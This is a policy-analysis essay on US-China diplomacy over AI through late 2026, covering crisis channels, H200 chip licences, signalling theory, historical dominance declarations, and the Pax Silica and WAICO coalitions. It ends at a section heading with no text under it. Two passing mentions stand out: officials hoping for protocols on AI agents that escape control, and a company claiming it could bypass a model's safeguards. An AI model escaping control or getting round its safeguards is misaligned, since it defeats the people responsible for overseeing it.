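Sending a delegation to the US-China talks on AI safety was poor evidence of either government's restraint. Former American officials argue in Chow (2026), *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, that such talks give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. That is a good reason to hold them, but a government bent on dominance would want the same insight. A refusal to attend might still have been worrying.

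Biden and Xi went further in Lima on 16 November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting. It changed almost nothing for the United States, which had adopted the policy in 2022, but it was more of a change for China, which American officials had publicly urged in May to make such a commitment.

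Nobody can verify the Lima statement by inspecting Chinese or American nuclear command systems. There was still good reason to believe it, because neither government wants software to start a nuclear war on its behalf. But neither side could learn much from it about the other's aims, since an expansionist government would also want to decide for itself when to use its nuclear weapons.

Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 produced an agreement to resume talks on AI. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes the Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun, who called the two countries "leading AI powers" that needed to work together. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit says that the presidents wanted a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, specialists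 considered the promise of the new channels uncertain.

The change in who handled the AI talks may have mattered more than the wording. Diplomats and technology officials had run the Geneva talks, but researchers at Fudan University noted that trade negotiators were now coordinating AI discussions. The researchers attributed this to convenience, since the trade teams met often, and expected the talks to turn towards export controls. Trade negotiators also deal in tariffs and licences, so they can offer something their own government would have to give up.

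By July, Chinese state media and commentators were saying that the Trump administration had asked for AI talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, according to Asia Times (2026). Dodge and Hochberg, the American opponents of AI arms control, had similarly explained China's proposals as the tactics of a country that was behind. If each side's sceptics treat an offer to talk as a sign of weakness, the offer can encourage them to press harder.

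### One agreement, two texts

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met China's vice premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September 2026. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry later described the AI part of their trade talks as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade mechanism. Bessent told CNBC that the two sides had agreed on an emergency line for AI incidents. He also hoped for protocols on dangers such as AI agents that escape control, as Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* reports.

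Xi's state visit to Washington followed within days. Each government published its own account of what they had agreed to, and ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The countries "established" it | The sides agree on its "establishment" |
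| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Communication channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and prefers "super intelligence", which he applies to the technology in general. The two texts therefore probably cover the same systems, but a reader who took "super intelligence" in its usual sense would think the American text covered only machines far more capable than people.

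*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House also said both sides had agreed to use Trump's term. The Chinese text doesn't use it. Either Beijing accepted the term and then ignored it, or the White House announced an agreement that China had not made. The word itself matters little, but the discrepancy is a reason to be careful with any American account of what Xi has accepted.

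On the day he received Xi at the White House, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position. A few hours later, standing beside Trump, Xi spoke instead of a responsibility to keep AI under human control. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, sees a gap between the administration's public posture and its private diplomacy, since Bessent was proposing a formal channel while Trump was rejecting guardrails. A Chinese planner would have had to guess whether Trump or Bessent spoke for the United States.

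Agreeing on a communication channel requires very little of a government, and this agreement left most of the details open. Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would qualify. Nearly two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

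Using the channel would be a much better signal of restraint than setting it up. A government that reported an escaped model of its own would be admitting a failure to its main rival and revealing where its own systems were weak. A government that wanted to avoid an accidental conflict might accept those consequences, but one secretly trying to gain an advantage would find them much harder to accept.

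Past crises give some reason to doubt that anyone would answer a call in an emergency. China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart in February 2023, just after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need to develop a habit of talking before an emergency. The two governments agreed in September to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026).

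### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Bessent raised expectations for the next meeting in a speech on 10 November 2026. He expected the two sides to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgement "firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Two days later a China Daily editorial (2026) welcomed dialogue but pointed out that Washington was calling for cooperation on AI while restricting high-technology exports. It called this a contradiction between words and deeds.

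Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI. AsiaOne reports that in the same interview he described the agreement as covering "major military actions" and "major military operation[s]". A drone that chose and attacked a single truck without human approval would break the first version of the agreement, but probably not the second.

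Beijing's account does not confirm either version. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The article does not mention military decisions. Xi had already used much the same words in Washington in September, and Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026) reports that the foreign minister, Wang Yi, used them again in October.

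Xinhua published its account before Bessent gave his interview, so its silence is not a denial. "Human control" could also cover weapons. But after Lima both governments put the sentence about nuclear weapons in writing, while after Shenzhen only an American official described an understanding on military AI. China does not appear to have confirmed it by early December. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported on 28 November that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

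Confirming the understanding would make it clearer, but wouldn't make it a signal that only a restrained state would send. American satellites can't see whether a Chinese officer approves each strike, and China has the same difficulty with American forces. An expansionist state could also keep the promise and still attack, with its own officers approving each strike.

Trump also reassured Xi personally, telling him that they would never have a problem as long as the two of them were in charge, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Xi had met Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012. Such gestures may help the two men trust each other, as the summits with Gorbachev helped Reagan, but they don't bind the two men's successors.

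It is also unclear whether the round of AI talks due in November took place. Bessent said in September that senior officials would meet in Shenzhen in about two months, and in his November speech he said the leaders' meeting would advance the dialogue. The two sides may have counted their discussions at the summit as that round. But on 17 November EconoTimes found no separate date for it, and on 24 November a photo caption in Abiri's Caixin commentary *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as set for that month.

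China's commerce ministry had announced the September session soon after it happened. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, it announced that the new US-China Board of Trade had met by video on 13 November. It would probably have announced a separate AI round too, so most likely none had taken place. Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### The H200 licences

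Washington has offered China access to advanced chips, which is more valuable than talks. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25 per cent of the proceeds. A rule issued in January 2026 set the conditions. The H200 is not Nvidia's best chip, but it is much more powerful than the H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market under earlier controls.

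The licences to sell good chips to China look like a costly signal, because a government that wanted the largest possible lead, as Jake Sullivan had put it, would be reluctant to grant them. A Chinese planner could reasonably take them as evidence that Trump cared less than Biden had about holding China back.

However, a government that wanted others to depend on it might issue the same licences. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, defended H20 sales on these grounds in July 2025, telling CNBC that the United States should sell China enough chips to get its developers "addicted" to American technology. If the H200 licences have the same purpose, they fail Kydd's test, because a government seeking AI dominance would gain from them, including through a share of the revenue.

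The US government can also reverse its policy, as it did when it stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025 and announced three months later that they could resume. A Chinese company that built its data centres around the H200 would give the US government a way to hurt it later, so China would need much of the trust that the concession was supposed to create before it could accept the concession.

Chinese regulators showed little of that trust. In July 2025, soon after Lutnick's interview, they summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20. Bessent was still describing a "paucity of orders" for the H200 in November 2026. But Beijing also wants to protect its own chipmakers, so the shortage of orders doesn't prove that it saw through an American trick or misread a sincere offer.

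Roytburg lists looser chip controls among Xi's main requests to Washington in September, when Chinese companies could already apply to buy the H200. Xi may have wanted better chips than the H200, or the machines to make them. He may also have objected to the controls in principle, since a licence leaves the decision with Washington. The *China Daily* editorial suggests that the licences had earned the United States little credit, although an official newspaper has reason to complain even when its government is privately pleased.

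Trump's officials also had to defend the policy at home. Bessent told his American audience on CNBC that the H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy because Trump had taken a "very firm line". American hawks wanted to hear that Trump had conceded little, but China was more likely to find the licences reassuring if they looked like a sacrifice, and Chinese officials could watch the same broadcast. That same week the Commerce Department tightened the rules on American chips in foreign data centres, which made the licences look even less like the start of a general relaxation.

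The licences were meant to signal American aims to China, but the Americans could learn very little about China's aims from its response, because a frightened government and an aggressive one might both prefer to make their own chips.

### What restraint in AI would have to look like

Soviet and American inspectors could count missiles and watch crews destroy them. Restraint in AI is harder to see. From abroad, a government that decides not to train a more powerful model looks the same as one that is training it in secret. Someone can copy a finished model in minutes, so destroying it in front of inspectors would not rule out other copies. Engineers can add a human approval step to a weapon for a demonstration and remove it afterwards with a software update.

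Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner of CSET, the Georgetown University research centre, applied signalling theory to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023). Besides tied hands and sunk costs, they discuss two types of cost that Quek has studied. The sender incurs instalment costs over time, as with a promise to submit to regular inspections. The sender incurs reducible costs at the start but can recover them later by behaving as promised.

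One example of restraint is Anthropic, which had a working version of its model Claude in the summer of 2022 but did not release it until after OpenAI had launched ChatGPT. The delay probably hurt Anthropic badly in the market, since ChatGPT became a household name. But few people outside the company knew about the delay at the time, so it could hardly reassure competitors while they were deciding how fast to move.

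Hardware is the easiest part of AI to watch, because large data centres need so much electricity and cooling that they are hard to hide. Yonadav Shavit, in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), proposes a way to check what their chips are doing. Each chip occasionally stores a snapshot of the model it is training, and the developer keeps a record of the whole training run. Inspectors later check that the snapshots on a sample of the chips match the record. A developer that trained a forbidden model would have to falsify the record or hide the chips.

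Inspections like these come closer to meeting Kydd's condition. A peaceful government would give up some commercial secrecy by accepting them, but a government with a hidden military programme might lose the programme. The scheme would still miss chips that a country had never declared. Neither Washington nor Beijing has offered the other anything like it.

Washington could also signal restraint by giving up some of its means of controlling other countries. Congress could guarantee a supply of certain chips for ten years, with compensation for buyers if a later president cut them off. The administration could drop its proposal for tariffs on allies that undercut American export controls. Either step would be a bigger sacrifice for a government seeking AI dominance than for one that only wanted AI leadership. China could make a similar commitment on gallium, germanium and antimony. It has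 so far only suspended its ban on exporting them to the United States, and could bind itself not to reimpose it.

Any of these would be a large first step for governments that trust each other so little. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told Ng that the two sides might begin with farm trade, which is easier than chips and could build trust. Dario Amodei suggested a similar approach to AI at the UN Security Council in September 2026. Countries would start with agreements they could all accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then build systems for verifying each other's promises.

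Kydd's theory supports starting small, but signing an agreement that every government would accept reveals little about any of them. A ban on AI-made biological weapons would be useful in the same way as the Lima statement, because even an expansionist state has reason to fear an epidemic. The parties would learn more about each other from verification. Letting inspectors in would be good evidence that a government had little to hide, but a refusal would be harder to interpret, because peaceful governments have secrets too.

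## Whether declared aims predict hegemonic conduct

A government that promises to dominate AI may only subsidise data centres, while one that promises very little may still use its chips or minerals to coerce other countries. Planners who want to know whether such promises predict conduct have to decide in advance which later acts would count as domination. Otherwise, someone who expects domination will see it in almost any policy.

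### What would count as a correct prediction

Hegemonic conduct includes refusing to sell chips abroad and making a sale depend on whom else the buyer deals with. It doesn't include selling chips abroad or subsidising the companies that sell them. Coercion is a narrower and more serious category, in which one government's threats or punishments make another give up something it wanted.

China's declared aim can be tested against its conduct since July 2017, when the State Council issued its plan, and the American aim against conduct since January 2025, when Trump returned to office and "dominance" became the official word. By early December 2026, there were therefore more than nine years of Chinese conduct to examine and less than two years of American conduct.

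The prediction that a state will act as a hegemon if it declares an aim of AI dominance fails if the state gains the power to do so and leaves other countries alone. Declared aims also don't help predict hegemonic conduct if the state already behaved that way before the declaration, or if states that declared no such aim behave that way just as often.

### The statements people remember

Hitler's published ambitions are famous because he acted on them. Hardly anyone remembers the grand declarations that leaders never acted on, so the best-known examples make declarations seem to predict conduct better than they do.

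Suppose 40 governments declare that they will lead the world in some technology, and 160 do not. Over the next ten years, 4 of the 40 coerce another country, and so do 16 of the 160. The rate is 10 per cent in both groups, so the declarations did not help predict coercion. But a historian who looks back from the acts of coercion for warnings will still find four governments that had announced their ambitions.

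Many governments have announced ambitious aims for AI. In its 2021 strategy, Britain set out to become a "global AI superpower", the United Arab Emirates wants to be among the leading nations by 2031, and South Korea aims to be one of the top three. None of these aims has caused much alarm abroad. But these countries have little ability to coerce others through AI, so their conduct doesn't show how a stronger state with the same aim would behave.

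Four older declarations by powerful states make a better comparison. They are not a random sample either, because people remember each for the alarm it caused.

### Japan's Fifth Generation computers

In 1982 Japan's trade ministry opened an institute in Tokyo to develop a "fifth generation" of computers that would reason from stored knowledge, run many processes at once and understand ordinary language. The project had ten years and a budget of roughly $400 million.

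By 1983, Japanese companies were already beating American ones in cars and memory chips. Edward Feigenbaum, an American computer scientist, and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned in a book that year that Japan might also take the lead in computing. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began its Strategic Computing Initiative the same year and spent about $1 billion over a decade on machine intelligence for uses such as a self-driving army vehicle and an electronic assistant for fighter pilots. DARPA had its own military reasons for the program, but the Japanese challenge helped it win money from Congress.

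The Japanese project ended in 1992 without the machines it was meant to produce. Ordinary computers had improved so quickly that few customers wanted specialised ones, and the ministry gave its software away to anyone who asked, including foreigners. Japan did not use the project to control another country. The main coercion in the computer industry in those years came from the United States. In 1987 President Reagan put 100 per cent tariffs on $300 million worth of Japanese electronics, accusing Japan of breaking an agreement on memory chips.

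### The Soviet promise to overtake America

In its programme of October 1961, the Soviet Communist Party promised that the Soviet Union would overtake American output per head within the decade. It also promised to build the material basis of a communist society by 1980, with free housing and public transport.

Americans disagreed about how seriously to take such claims. When Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, boasted that his country would outproduce America by 1970, President Kennedy compared him to a hunter who had picked the place on the wall to hang a tiger's skin before catching the tiger. Paul Samuelson was less dismissive, and suggested in the 1961 edition of his widely used economics textbook that Soviet national income might overtake America's as early as 1984. The most famous American response to Soviet competition that year, the decision to go to the Moon, came after Yuri Gagarin's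 flight in April and before the Party had published even a draft of the programme.

The Soviet economy never caught up, and the Party dropped the timetable when it revised the programme in 1986. Soviet coercion continued. East Germany began building the Berlin Wall, with Soviet backing, two weeks after the draft programme appeared in 1961, and Soviet tanks entered Czechoslovakia in 1968. The Soviet army's crushing of the Hungarian uprising in 1956 was a much better warning for the Czechs than any production target.

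### The Pentagon's leaked draft

On 8 March 1992 the *New York Times* published details of a draft of the Pentagon's Defense Planning Guidance, a classified document that tells the armed services what to prepare for. The draft said America's first objective was to "prevent the re-emergence of a new rival". It also called for discouraging other advanced industrial countries from challenging American leadership.

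Officials did not expect foreigners to read the Pentagon's 1992 draft Defense Planning Guidance, so it was better evidence of their thinking than a speech would have been. Senator Joe Biden complained that they were proposing a Pax Americana. The Pentagon soon rewrote the draft in milder language, but critics of American power, in China and elsewhere, have quoted the original ever since.

Whether the draft predicted American conduct depends on the end date one chooses. During the 1990s the United States cut its defence budget and brought home most of its troops in Europe. It also supported China's entry into the World Trade Organization, which helped its most likely future rival grow rich. Anyone judging the draft in 2000 would probably have concluded that it no longer guided American policy.

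Several of the officials behind the 1992 draft Defense Planning Guidance returned to power in 2001, including Dick Cheney as vice president and Paul Wolfowitz as deputy defence secretary. The National Security Strategy of 2002 said that American forces would be strong enough to dissuade adversaries from trying to match them, and in 2003 the United States invaded Iraq. The attacks of 11 September 2001 had changed American politics by then, so the draft was perhaps a better guide to what those officials would do given the chance than to what the country would do.

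### Made in China 2025

China's State Council issued "Made in China 2025" in May 2015. The plan covered ten industries, including robotics, aircraft, electric vehicles and advanced chips, and set a target for China to supply 70 per cent of its own core components and basic materials by 2025.

American officials read Made in China 2025 as a plan to push foreign companies out of China and then beat them everywhere else. The US Trade Representative cited it repeatedly in a March 2018 report on Chinese trade practices, and Trump's first tariffs based on the report took effect that July. Chinese officials began to play down the plan, and Premier Li Keqiang left it out of his annual report in March 2019.

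China continued the subsidies and the drive for self-sufficiency after it stopped promoting "Made in China 2025" by name. By 2025 it led the world in electric vehicles, batteries and high-speed rail, though it still lagged in airliners and the most advanced chips. An American planner who took the official silence about the plan in 2019 for a change of policy would have been mostly wrong.

China has also used its industrial position against other countries. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for several rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for motors and magnets. It was retaliating against American tariffs, but factories in Europe and Japan ran short too. In October it announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export some products containing even small amounts of Chinese rare earths, then suspended those rules for a year.

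Made in China 2025 was a poor predictor of China's later use of supply chains as leverage, because the plan concerned China's own factories and barely addressed control over other countries' supplies. China's past conduct was a better guide. Its rare-earth shipments to Japan stopped for weeks in 2010 during a dispute over a detained trawler captain, although Beijing denied ordering an embargo. In an April 2020 speech, published that autumn in the Party magazine *Qiushi*, Xi called for making international supply chains more dependent on China so that it could deter foreigners from cutting off its supplies. His government used this method five years later.

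### The American export drive

On the day the White House published the 2025 Action Plan, Trump signed an order creating a programme to export complete packages of American AI. Each package had to include hardware, data, models, cybersecurity and applications. By July 2026 companies had submitted 78 applications to take part (International Trade Administration, *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps*, 2026). In November the Commerce Department chose 33 groups of companies, one of which included the software firm Salesforce (Stan, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, 2026).

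The US Department of Commerce calls the packages a "menu" for foreign buyers, which implies that buyers can decline them. Some of the programme's American critics thought it was doing too little to influence other countries. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, urged the administration to use the programme as a tool of statecraft rather than approve deals that companies would pursue anyway.

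The support includes government lobbying, federal finance and faster review of export licences. But companies need those licences only because the government requires them, so each new licensing requirement makes faster review more valuable.

The November 2026 rule on foreign data centres added such requirements for Malaysia and four other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) exempts companies headquartered in the United States if they report what they ship. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian company can.

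The rule also threatens governments directly. The department will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may restrict their exports to the United States, require more licences or downgrade their status in the American control system. The 2025 Action Plan had proposed tariffs against countries that undercut American export controls, so in this case a declared policy predicted hegemonic conduct, or at least a formal threat of it.

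Biden's administration did not make dominance its slogan, but it issued wider chip controls than Trump's, the opposite of what the two presidents' language alone would have suggested. In January 2025, a week before leaving office, it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have exempted fewer than twenty close allies from most of its restrictions and limited how many advanced chips most other countries could buy. Trump's officials announced in May 2025, before anyone had enforced the rule, that they would rescind it, and the November rule formally did so.

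### When Washington cut off its own customers

On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that export controls now applied to two of its newest AI models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The controls covered everywhere outside the United States and foreigners inside it, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). An official told Axios that another company had claimed it could bypass Mythos's safeguards, and that Anthropic had not agreed to pause the release. Anthropic then withdrew Fable 5 entirely, according to Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026).

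The order was hegemonic conduct, since it denied an American product to both allies and rivals, but it is poor evidence that the declared aim predicted such conduct, because it worked against that aim. The Action Plan's goal was for the world to adopt American AI, and customers are less likely to build on a product they may lose overnight. Dean Ball, who had advised Trump on AI, told Axios that the strategy behind the export programme was "no longer relevant" to the government's decision makers.

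Cameron Kerry, who was acting commerce secretary in 2013, compared the cut-off to that year's revelations about American surveillance, which led foreign customers to look for alternatives. In *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, Kerry (2026) notes that some 46 countries were already putting public money into about 135 projects to build their own AI. Henna Virkkunen, the European Union's commissioner for technology, called the order another wake-up call for Europe.

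### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is a State Department initiative to secure supplies of chips, AI and critical minerals among friendly countries. It began in December 2025 with a nonbinding declaration. According to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a second summit in June 2026 added ten partners, including the European Union, Germany and Kazakhstan, for a total of 24. The United States and 34 other countries also signed a looser statement on AI opportunity.

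American officials have described the purpose of the Pax Silica partnership in incompatible ways. The Tribune quotes a State Department announcement that it is "not about isolating others". But Jacob Helberg, the undersecretary of state who runs it, told Politico that coordinated economic policies could "basically block" the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building infrastructure abroad, by denying China the chance to buy ports and transport routes (Gizmodo's *Trump Administration Wants to Achieve Pax Silica Through AI* repeats the remark). A planner in Beijing would give Helberg's remark more weight, because the State Department gave up nothing by making its assurance.

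For several months Pax Silica looked too weak to isolate anyone. Bean defends it in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, but lists complaints that it is nonbinding, unfocused and centred on the United States. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) saw it as a way to promote American technology, and noted that its declaration mentions artificial intelligence seven times and semiconductors only once. In July the State Department offered money for three projects worth between $1 million and $50 million each, starting with a scheme to speed up shipments through Panama's ports.

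### "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing"

In August 2026 Reuters obtained a draft State Department letter that would make Pax Silica stricter. AsiaOne's *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (2026), which carries the Reuters report, says the letter was for the 35 signatories of the June statement (34 foreign governments, if the United States is one of the 35). The draft told them to "choose deliberately" and warned that signing the Pax Silica declaration was a commitment that ruled out membership of "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own".

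The letter did not name China, but an American official told Reuters that its message was "you can't have it both ways". The obvious rival initiative was the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China had founded in July. Kazakhstan was the only country known to have joined both.

The draft attaches a condition to access, so it counts as a hegemonic act, though a mild one. A country that ignored the condition would lose its place in a nonbinding coalition and a share in joint investment projects. None of the passages Reuters quotes threatens anyone's supply of chips, which matters more to most of these governments.

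Reuters could not establish when the department meant to send the letter, or whether officials might still change it. The news site Al Manassa also described it as unsent, and the department does not appear to have sent it since. The leak may still have had some of the letter's intended effect, since every government on the list could read the warning in the newspapers without Washington having to carry it out.

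On 19 August, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian replied that China opposed forming camps in AI and that each country had the right to choose its partners according to its own conditions and needs (ChinaTechNews, *China pushes back as US urges countries to pick sides*, 2026). This principle also suited China's interests. Most of the countries on the list already used American technology, so China could only gain from their freedom to add a second supplier.

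### What China has done since 2017

China has easily beaten its 2017 plan's targets for its core AI industry, which were 400 billion yuan by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030. The industry was worth over 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). But the plan deserves only part of the credit, because officials can decide which companies count as "core" and almost nobody in 2017 foresaw the worldwide boom that followed ChatGPT.

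Whether China met its technology goal is harder to judge. The United States still has far more computing power, but the 2017 plan's goal was only for some technologies to be world-leading by 2025, and China's open-weight models are strong candidates. *Washington tells allies to pick a side in the AI race* (Lazarus, 2026) reports that Alibaba's AI had become the most downloaded in the world by August 2026.

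Free models give China influence, though perhaps less control than American officials fear. Alibaba cannot take back a model that a Kenyan company has already downloaded. Emily Weinstein, who works at the congressional commission on China, worries more about the equipment that models run on. In Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026), she warns that China can offer this equipment free or very cheaply, and that countries could come to rely on systems that don't work with American ones. Beijing could then pressure those countries by threatening to withhold the equipment.

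Beijing has been weighing restrictions on foreign access to some of China's leading models, according to AsiaOne. If it stopped releasing new ones, users abroad would keep the models they already had but fall behind. The motive might be domestic security, much as it was for Washington in the Anthropic affair, but that would not make foreign customers any better off.

China's main diplomatic project, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), has so far been more welcoming. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan, Laos, Indonesia and Kazakhstan, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. WAICO's stated purposes are to promote cooperation on AI and make the technology beneficial, safe and fair. Xi presented it as a way to meet the needs of developing countries, and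 China also offers them open models, training and help with infrastructure.

None of the purposes that Xinhua lists would require a member to give up American technology. At the conference that followed, Beijing seated Kazakhstan's president next to Xi, three weeks after his government had joined Pax Silica. This is only weak evidence against hegemonic conduct, because China is competing with an established rival and is not yet in a position to turn away countries that also buy American technology. The better test would be how China treats members that want to leave once they depend on Chinese systems.

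China has been much less gentle with minerals, where it does have a near-monopoly.

### How other countries responded

Kazakhstan shows that a smaller country can work with both the United States and China on AI. Both of its national supercomputers run on Nvidia's H200 chips, and its two main Kazakh-language models build on models from the American company Meta, according to RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*. It is planning a $10 billion data centre complex in the coal-mining city of Ekibastuz with an American developer. It also buys technology from China, and it has minerals that the United States wants.

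Kazakhstan did not choose between the two groups in response to the State Department's leaked draft. On 2 October 2026, seven weeks after the leak, Kazakh companies and the American developer's local arm signed an initial agreement to build a data centre. RUSI still listed Kazakhstan as a member of both groups later that month, and *Kazakhstan Turns Its Dual AI Partnerships Into Regional Security Agenda* (Kemelova, 2026) treated both partnerships as current in November. The November chip rule also left Kazakhstan off its list of five countries, although Kazakhstan would have been the obvious target if Washington had wanted to punish double membership. Singapore, one of the first countries to sign the Pax Silica declaration, is on the list because officials worry about smuggling.

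The United States does have leverage over Kazakhstan, however. Kazakhstan's first supercomputer started late because the country had to wait for an American export licence. That was in 2024, before Trump returned to office.

Richer partners have also signed up to Pax Silica without giving up their independence. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents the initiative as good for supply chains and European business, but the EU was also promoting digital sovereignty. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that his country sought "strategic autonomy" by working with trusted partners.

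Helberg called digital sovereignty "backward and counterproductive", but four months earlier Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser who had signed the Action Plan, offered to help other countries achieve strategic autonomy. Governments have to guess which of these positions they will face. Seth (2026) reports in *Philippines, sovereignty, Pax Silica Industrial Hub* that Helberg has had to answer suggestions that the hub planned for the Philippines could weaken Manila's jurisdiction over its own territory.

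Washington has also tried persuasion. In April 2026 the State Department told its diplomats to warn foreign governments about alleged theft of American AI by DeepSeek and other Chinese companies, according to Dawn's *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft by DeepSeek* (2026).

The clearest case of a foreign partner giving something up came earlier, while Biden was president and before anyone had drafted a letter. In December 2023, G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi whose chairman is the Emirates' national security adviser, said it would phase out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. It wanted American chips, and American officials had objected to its Chinese connections. Four months later, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it. The Emirates got a great deal in return, so "coerced" may be too strong, but an important partner did choose a side under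 American pressure.

Malaysia is another possible case. In July 2025, after Washington complained about smuggling, it began requiring permits to re-export American AI chips. It announced the requirement nine days before the White House published the Action Plan. No government is publicly known to have left WAICO or refused Chinese AI because of the August draft.

### Do the two countries' policies converge?

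In 2025 the law and security journal Just Security published two opposite readings of the American and Chinese AI plans from that July. One of them, *The AI Action Plans*, contrasts the American language of dominance with the Chinese language of cooperation, then argues that the two countries' policies are becoming alike. Both governments want their own industries to adopt AI quickly. Both also promote exports and open models to win customers and set standards abroad, and treat safety as a real concern that must not hold up development.

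If that is right, a planner who ignored the slogans would have predicted spending and regulation better than one who studied them. Just Security's *Dueling Strategies for Global AI Leadership?* finds some of the same themes, including more infrastructure and wider use, but concludes that the plans diverge, with Washington seeking deregulation and American control of supply chains and Beijing seeking shared standards and international forums.

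The two articles conflict less than their titles suggest, because they compare different things. The case for convergence is strongest on domestic policy, but the Chinese plan is a poor source on that subject because Beijing wrote it mainly for foreigners. China's "AI Plus" guidance, which contains instructions for Chinese officials, supports the claim about adoption much better.

The first article itself notes that Washington, unlike Beijing, meant to export selectively, favouring countries that joined its alliance and copied its controls. This difference matters most for predicting hegemonic conduct, and it has held up so far, since of the two only the United States has drafted a demand for exclusive loyalty. But the two countries' market positions could explain this just as well as their intentions could. The United States, as market leader, has more to gain from exclusive customers, while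 China, as challenger, has more to gain from customers willing to try something new.

The two governments have since both moved toward restricting some of their own models, which neither plan announced. Both plans had praised open models in July 2025. Within about a year, Washington had put two closed American models under export controls, and Beijing was considering limits on its own best models.

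### Effort, success and control

Testing whether a declaration came true means testing three predictions: that the state will make a serious effort, that it will succeed, and that it will use its position to control others. The results differ greatly across the cases.

| Declared aim | Serious effort? | Success? | Hegemonic conduct afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation computers, 1982 | Yes | No | No |
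| Soviet programme, 1961 | Yes | No | Yes, but it had begun earlier |
| Pentagon draft, 1992 | Little until 2001 | No equal rival emerged in that decade | Yes, mostly after 2001 |
| Made in China 2025 | Yes | In several industries | Yes, through minerals, with a precedent in 2010 |
| China's AI plan, 2017 | Yes | Ahead of its industry targets | No clear case involving AI |
| American AI dominance, 2025 | Yes | Still leads, but others can contest it | Yes, but it had begun earlier |

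Declarations were most reliable as predictors of effort. Only the Pentagon draft was followed by years of cuts, and it had never been published as a national aim. A public programme usually has a budget and officials who will be embarrassed if nothing happens.

Declared aims were much worse at predicting success than at predicting conduct. Japan and the Soviet Union both made large efforts and failed, though some well-informed Americans had expected each to succeed. China's AI industry passed its 2030 target by 2025, which most readers of the 2017 plan would not have predicted.

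Hegemonic conduct followed four of the six declarations, but in three of those four the state had already behaved in much the same way. The fourth, the Pentagon draft, is only a partial exception, because the United States had readily used force before 1992. Six cases are also far too few for a reliable rate, and someone who counted the August letter as a trivial draft, or the rare-earth rules as simple retaliation, would fill in the last column differently.

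### Better predictors than a slogan

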